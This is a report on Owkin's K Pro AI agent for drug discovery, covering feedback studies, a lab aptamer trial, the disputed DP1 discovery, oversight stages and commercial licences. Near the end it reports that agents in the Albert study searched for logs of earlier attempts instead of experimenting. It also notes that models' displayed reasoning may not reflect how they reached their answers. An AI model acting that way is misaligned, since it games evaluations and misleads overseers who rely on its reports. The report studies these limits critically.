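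Owkin offers three explanations for the disagreement: its model was stronger, related genes in its dataset tend to have related effects, and it ran more repeats. The first fits both studies, because Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than the Claude model Gupta and colleagues used, also gained little in Owkin's test. The number of repeats is less convincing, because Gupta and colleagues averaged five runs per dataset, which should have been enough to notice a 44% gain. Owkin did not run Sonnet 4.6 on the earlier datasets or try the hybrid method on its own dataset, so it has not tested these explanations directly.

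A much larger study in September 2026 partly settled the matter in Owkin's favour. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,389 past gene screens at the drug maker Genentech and tested methods on 20 of them, again with ten rounds of 100 genes. Every language model they tested did worse without the results of earlier rounds.

The effect was much smaller than Owkin's, though. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.38 times as many hits as random choice without results and 4.71 times as many with them, a gain of about 8%. Four other models gained between 9% and 14%. This may be because Edwards and colleagues picked test screens for which a language model could already make useful guesses from the description, leaving less for feedback to add. Owkin's dataset and its list of prefixes may also have made the lessons unusually easy to learn.

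Edwards and colleagues then trained a small model, AssayFormer, only to choose genes. It takes a description of the experiment and a list of the genes tested so far, each marked as a hit or a miss, and scores every untested gene. The researchers trained it on 1,349 past screens, first to predict results they had hidden and then to choose genes over whole campaigns, rewarding it for hits beyond those that a version without access to the results would have found. In one screen, its fourth batch of 100 genes contained 11 hits when the model had the earlier results and 7 when it did not.

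| Method | Hits relative to random choice |
|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues' hybrid method | 2.39 |
| Owkin's register agent | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.81 |
| AssayFormer | 4.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro for three rounds, then AssayFormer | 5.67 |

AssayFormer alone was barely ahead of the best language model. The language models started well and levelled off, while AssayFormer started slowly and improved as results came in, which is why combining them worked best. The register agent's low score is not quite a fair measure of Owkin's method, because these screens report only hits and misses, so the agent lacked the extra cell measurements it had in Owkin's study.

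AssayFormer's score more than doubled as the number of past screens in its training grew, whereas making the model larger hardly helped. That is encouraging for Owkin, whose case depends on having the right data. But those screens recorded what happened when someone changed a gene, which Owkin's patient records mostly cannot show.

The value of repeated feedback also depends on the task. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, replayed 36 experiments on protein mutations in batches of 96 measurements. Claude Opus 5 could adjust the program that predicted the mutations' effects and the rule for choosing what to measure next. Consulting it after every batch gave no detectable gain over consulting it once at the start. This suggests that a good first recommendation can account for much of what looks like learning. However, the result does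 not rule out a small benefit, and the task differs from Owkin's, in which the model picks each gene itself.

### Agents in a real laboratory

All of these studies replayed stored data. Owkin acknowledges that its agents received clean results instantly, whereas real experiments are noisy and take days or weeks. It says the most important open question is whether the advantage holds in live experiments. The AI part of each campaign cost about $1.50, so in a real laboratory almost all of the time and money would go to the experiments.

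In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues at Google (2026) have since tested agents over three rounds of real experiments. In each round, the agents designed roughly 1,000 aptamers, short strands of DNA meant to stick to a chosen protein. People ran the laboratory tests and returned the raw counts. From the second round, the agents analysed these counts themselves and planned the next designs.

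| Target protein | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0% | 26.0% | 42.1% |
| Myoglobin | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |

The percentages are the share of new designs that bound their target. The fall for myoglobin in round two is the most informative result, because the agents had to work out what had gone wrong. They had favoured a folded shape called a G-quadruplex, which turned out to stick to almost anything, including the beads used in the test. The agents found this in the raw counts and moved most of the next batch to other shapes. The share of myoglobin binders that bound only myoglobin fell from 75% to 19% in round two and recovered to 72% in round three.

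This is closer to what Clozel has in mind than the search for genes with similar names. The agents used noisy data to find a flaw in their own strategy, then corrected it. But the study does not show how much of the improvement came from feedback. The first round used Google's Co-Scientist and the later ones a purpose-built system with more tools, so the change of system could explain part of the early gain for thrombin. The rise between rounds two and three is better evidence that feedback helped, because the system stayed the same. Still, unlike Owkin's study, this one had no comparison group of agents working without feedback, and Cutts and colleagues say that future trials will need one.

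In follow-up tests on thrombin, the four strongest binders were all based on aptamers already in the scientific literature. The designs the agents invented from scratch bound weakly or not measurably.

Cutts and colleagues chose aptamers because they are quick and cheap to test, at about ten days a round and $3 a strand. They estimate that a round of protein or antibody design takes three to six weeks. Owkin has a laboratory that works with organoids, small lab-grown tissues, but it has not published a comparable trial in which its agents choose experiments there over several rounds.

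## Human oversight and the reception of K Pro

Clozel considers every AI-generated hypothesis wrong until proven, and he describes four stages of proof. The finding must first be replicated in independent patient data. Experts then examine the proposed mechanism, researchers test it in organoids and gene-edited cells, and the last stage is a clinical trial.

### Who decides at each stage

In the first stage, someone chooses the patients and the pass mark, and a statistical comparison then determines the result. Béal told R&D World that Owkin usually tries to check hypotheses both against its existing patient data and in the laboratory. The existing data provide an independent check only if the AI did not use the same patients to find the hypothesis.

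The pass mark matters because an AI can produce thousands of ideas. If 1,000 wrong hypotheses each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 get through. Requiring those to pass again in a second, independent group of patients would cut that to two or three. Even a pattern that holds in every hospital may not be causal, which is why the later stages exist.

Experts make the decisions in the second stage and can reject a correlation that has no plausible explanation. This is hard to reconcile with Clozel's view that biology is too complex for the human mind alone. If he is right, some true mechanisms will look implausible to experts, and a strict panel would reject the discoveries he most wants.

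In the third stage, an experiment determines whether a hypothesis holds, although people choose which hypotheses to test. Editing a gene provides the causal evidence that patient records mostly lack. However, organoids are laboratory models, and Clozel argues for using patient data on the grounds that such models often give misleading results. Béal also wants the AI to design the experiments that test its own hypotheses. Someone would then have to check that those experiments could disprove them.

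The fourth stage depends on what happens to patients. Regulators and ethics committees must approve a trial before it starts, whatever software proposed the drug.

### OKN4395 and the INVOKE trial

Owkin is testing a drug at this last stage, OKN4395, in a trial called INVOKE. Some tumours exploit prostaglandins, hormone-like molecules that can hold back the immune system. OKN4395 blocks three of the receptors that prostaglandins act on: EP2, EP4 and DP1.

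Owkin (2024) announced on 23 May 2024 that it had licensed the drug OKN4395 from the Swiss company Idorsia. It credited the drug to ten years of work by Idorsia and its collaborators, and called the chemistry a feat that generative AI had yet to achieve. Owkin's AI tools had helped select the drug. One profiled the activity of the EP2 and EP4 receptors from tissue images and molecular data, and another ranked more than 30 types of cancer by how relevant those receptors were.

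The first INVOKE patient received the drug on 22 January 2025, according to an Owkin press release (2025). K Pro came out that October, according to PharmiWeb's *Owkin unveils K Pro, first agentic AI co-pilot built for biopharma* (2025). So Owkin obtained the drug almost 17 months before launching K Pro, and the trial began almost nine months before the launch.

Yet in June Owkin (2026) wrote that K Pro had "uncovered the PGD2-DP1 axis as a novel immunosuppressive mechanism". PGD2 is the prostaglandin that acts on DP1. In January 2025 Owkin had already listed DP1 as one of the drug's targets and described its pathway as "known to be immunosuppressive", citing a review from 2024. Chawla, Kuttschreuter and colleagues (2025) also named all three receptors in *INVOKE*, four months before K Pro's launch.

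Owkin may be referring to a narrower discovery. It says its internal data showed that, in some tumours, DP1 signalling completely cancels the benefit of blocking EP2 and EP4. K Pro could have found this after its launch, or an internal version could have found it earlier. Owkin could also be using the newer name for K1.0, the software it credited in January 2025 with helping to take the drug from selection to trial. In each case, the product that customers can now license did not choose OKN4395 or get it into patients. It may still have made a valuable contribution by helping to explain why DP1 matters and which patients stand to benefit.

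The first part of INVOKE tests the safety of increasing doses of OKN4395, alone and with the immunotherapy pembrolizumab. The second part adds four groups of patients and tests for early signs that the drug acts on tumours. In June 2026 Owkin agreed to add a combination with another immunotherapy, tislelizumab. Good results would mostly be due to Idorsia's chemistry and Owkin's earlier tools.

AI also helps judge the results. For the second part, Owkin planned to build an external control group, using records of other patients to estimate how the trial's patients would have fared without the drug. If the trial enrols healthier people than those in the records, the drug will look better than it is. A randomised control group avoids most of this problem but needs more patients and time.

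### Consistent answers can be wrong

Clozel prefers to judge AI systems by their reliability. A drug company can hardly act on a ranking of targets that changes with each request. Inconsistency also limits accuracy, because a system that gives its most common answer to a question 70% of the time cannot be right about that question more than 70% of the time.

But consistency doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time. A user who gets the same answer ten times learns that the software is consistent but gains no new evidence about the disease. Owkin saw this problem with the model that proposed the protein CXCR4 for every type of cancer. The error that put mutations in the wrong group in K Pro would also have appeared in every repeat run.

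Reliability is a better measure if it means being dependably right, as in Clozel's stricter definition of BASI. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, including some the system should decline. Owkin's *Can we trust AI when it comes to biology?* (2025) describes one technique, uncertainty quantification, which warns users when a prediction falls outside what the model handles well. It also acknowledges that developers can reduce language models' fabrications but not eliminate them.

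### What the displayed reasoning can show

Clozel's other safeguard is that K Pro shows every step of its reasoning. It provides both the software's log of each analysis and a language model's explanation of why it reached its conclusion.

The log is the stronger evidence because a reviewer can rerun an analysis, see which patients it included and check whether a different choice changes the result. Weinberger told PharmaVoice that customers need this because they may base a hundred-million-dollar decision on one graph: "I want to know how this graph was produced".

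The explanation is harder to trust, because a model can write a sensible argument that did not produce its answer. In October 2025 Owkin wrote that most major models could not explain the biological reasoning behind their answers. It expected training on curated biological data, as with OwkinZero, to help. But after training on mixed questions, OwkinZero's answers had often matched its reasoning less well. The problem could be smaller in Claude, which does K Pro's general reasoning, but visible reasoning may still not show how a model reached its answer.

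A better check is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Owkin did this when it shuffled the results in its feedback study. K Pro's users could test an important claim the same way, for instance by removing the dataset that supposedly supports it. If K Pro still recommends the same target just as confidently, its explanation is probably not the real reason for the recommendation.

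### More output than people can review

Such checks take time, and Béal doubts that people will have enough of it. He told R&D World that AI agents can already generate "way more material" than "we can possibly review as human beings in our lifetime". Weinberger said that K Pro takes hours or days on a question that would take a team weeks. If a reviewer needs a day to check an analysis, the check adds little time to one that took a team four weeks. But if K Pro finishes an analysis every day, the reviewer can keep up with only a single stream of questions, not with the thousands of AI scientists that Clozel imagines.

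Owkin uses language models to judge hypotheses. Each model scores them on one quality, such as novelty, feasibility or whether the finding would replicate, because, according to Béal, one model is rarely good at judging everything. The scores help Owkin decide which ideas get scarce laboratory time. Owkin also samples ideas that fail so that the system can learn from them and calibrate its scores better.

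With only one judge for each quality, no other judge catches its mistakes, such as the novelty judge's mistakes about novelty. If three independent judges assessed the same quality and each wrongly approved 20% of bad ideas, all three would approve fewer than 1% of them. The improvement would be smaller if the judges ran on similar models, which tend to make similar mistakes. In Owkin's own experiment, the judges rewarded a proposal about a gene that does not exist.

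The judges also limit human oversight, because experts at Clozel's second stage see only the hypotheses that scored well. They can catch bad ideas among these, but they never see good ideas that the judges rejected. Sampling failures could expose those mistaken rejections only if some low-scoring ideas also go to experts or the laboratory. A small random sample would be enough to estimate how often the judges are wrong.

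### Which decisions stay with people

In its June 2026 release on a deal with the French drug maker Sanofi, Owkin (2026) promised that scientists would shape every hypothesis and decision, and it later repeated this promise for Estonia. Its standard description of K Pro four days before the Sanofi release had not included the promise. Owkin also said in the release that its technology would let the industry "ultimately automate" some of the hardest problems in research and development.

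Owkin's long-term aim is an AI that works without human intervention at every step. This is compatible with human oversight if people approve a few major decisions, such as which target to pursue or when to start a trial, and the AI handles everything in between. But scientists would then no longer shape every hypothesis and decision, and would see only a small share of them after software had made the rest.

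Owkin has not said which approvals would remain. On its vision page, Owkin writes that AI should "reason, decide, and discover, not just assist", and that its AI scientist will be able to run "large parts of drug discovery on its own". "Large parts" implies that people would do the rest, but Owkin does not specify there what the rest is, or mention human approval in its description of the 2030 stage. Trials would still need approval from regulators and ethics committees because the law requires it.

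Weinberger thinks AI might take over the review itself. He described to PharmaVoice the idea that as models improve "you can remove the human from a lot of those steps", perhaps because a model reviews better than a person. He does not expect this to put most researchers out of work, and says Owkin still has a big team that builds skills, verifies data and asks the right questions. If a model did review better, using a human reviewer instead would make the results worse. To find out, Owkin would have to compare model and human reviews with what later proved true, which can take years in drug development.

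### What customers have bought

A week before K Pro's launch, Owkin described the drug industry as still sceptical of AI. It counted 31 drugs in human trials from eight leading AI drug discovery companies as of 2024, nine of them in Phase II or III, and called these "modest numbers given the investment and hype". Several large companies have since paid for K Pro, mostly for purposes other than discovering new biology.

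AstraZeneca took a three-year licence for K Pro in May 2026. Owkin is building agents for AstraZeneca that analyse and forecast the competition around particular targets, drugs and trials. This analysis is useful to executives deciding where to invest, but K Pro could do it well without providing a better understanding of disease than existing software. The only performance figures in the announcement are for a different product, which screens breast cancer images for signs of inherited BRCA mutations. Owkin has since spun off the diagnostics business that works on that product.

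Sanofi's licence, signed in June 2026, runs for five years. Owkin will build three specialist agents for Sanofi, initially for "competitive intelligence and decision support", Béal told R&D World. Owkin will consider the deal a success in the near term if it delivers the three agents to a high standard and Sanofi uses K Pro more and is satisfied with it. Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, said he hoped the agents would help its teams work with more speed, depth and confidence.

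Sanofi is also a major investor in Owkin. *Sanofi deepens its Owkin bet with a five-year deal to build bespoke* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it invested $180 million in 2021. That is roughly three fifths of the $300 million or so that Owkin has raised. The investment weakens the licence as an independent endorsement, since Sanofi gains if Owkin succeeds. But the two companies have worked together since 2021, so Sanofi knows what it is buying. Buntz also notes that Sanofi is not relying on Owkin alone. In January it expanded a parallel deal, worth up to $16 million, with CytoReason, which also sells AI agents.

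The September agreements appear closer to Clozel's main purpose. Boehringer Ingelheim's agreement covers its drug discovery operations, according to pharmaphorum. Owkin is licensing both K Pro and patient data to Servier for cancer research (Owkin, 2026).

The licences show that AstraZeneca and Sanofi expect K Pro to be worth its price, but they are not evidence that it leads to better drugs. They will probably come up for renewal before such evidence exists. AstraZeneca's ends in 2029 and Sanofi's in 2031, and a drug begun in 2026 would still be unapproved by then, even on the fast schedule that Owkin's panellists thought possible. The companies could learn sooner by comparing how many targets chosen with and without K Pro are confirmed in the laboratory.

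Some reported benefits are hard to assess. The Innovator's *How Agentic AI Is Changing Healthcare*, which quotes Clozel saying "Everything will be agenticized", credits Owkin's AI with shortening trials by up to three years, or 35%. That implies an original length of about eight and a half years, which is long for a single trial, so the figure may refer to a whole programme. The article does not name the trial, and it cautions that long-term clinical validation of AI agents in healthcare is still limited.

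### The hospital test

Gustave Roussy announced a test of K Pro on 21 July 2026. The test will focus first on the hospital's molecular tumour board, a group of specialists who match patients to treatments based on tumour biology. K Pro will find evidence and interpret molecular profiles for the board. The hospital will also try K Pro on its large collections of tumour data to see whether agents find anything that standard analysis software misses.

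This is closer to patient care than the commercial licences are, and both partners intend to publish the results. Its value will depend on what K Pro is compared with, but the announcement does not specify a comparison group or a measure of success. The partners hope for "faster, better-informed decisions", and speed is easy to measure. To assess quality, two boards could consider the same cases, one with K Pro and one without, and other specialists could rate the recommendations without knowing which board made them. That would still measure only expert opinion, and finding out whether patients live longer would take more people and more time. Gustave Roussy is also Owkin's partner in a European project on biomedical data, so a repeat at an unconnected hospital would provide stronger evidence.

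### Doubts about AI scientists in general

Researchers outside Owkin have tested whether AI scientists can discover anything beyond what their models learned in training. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a system built at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. Albert's agents explore, propose theories, choose the next experiment and carry it out. They worked for up to 24 hours in each of five simulated worlds, where about five hidden rules differed from real-world science, so recalling textbooks was little help.

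OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in genetics, ecology or physics, and each of those worlds had rules that no model found. These failures may not last, because scores had risen sharply over the previous six months and stronger models have appeared since.

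The scoring kept each model's best result from three attempts at a world and did not penalize wrong claims. A system that found three real rules and invented two others therefore scored the same as one that found only the three real rules. This leniency matters for Clozel's rule because, in drug research, a team could work in the laboratory for months on each invented rule.

Rowstron and Chadha also found that some agents looked for logs of earlier attempts when they could reach them, instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. They do not regard this as cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence, but the attempts were no longer independent. Clozel's first stage has the same weakness, because a successful replication proves little if the agent can search the patient data that Owkin will later use to check its work.

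In a second test, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material with few experiments. Simply letting it write code or remember strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little, and some models spent their budget on oversized optimisation programs. The result is a caution for Owkin, which relies on improving the tools and instructions around Claude. But Owkin's tools also give Claude patient data it would otherwise lack, while the code and memory gave Albert no new facts.

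In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and four colleagues (2026) accept that several AI scientists have produced findings that laboratories confirmed, but they describe the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". They contrast biology with mathematics, where software can check a proposed solution at almost no cost, so an AI can try huge numbers of them. A biological test is slow and expensive, and usually settles only part of the question.

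Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists choose which experiments to run while AI continually reviews hypotheses against new results and keeps a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it. If the record were complete, an outsider could use it to count how many of a system's hypotheses had failed, which is impossible from the reasoning shown beside a single answer.
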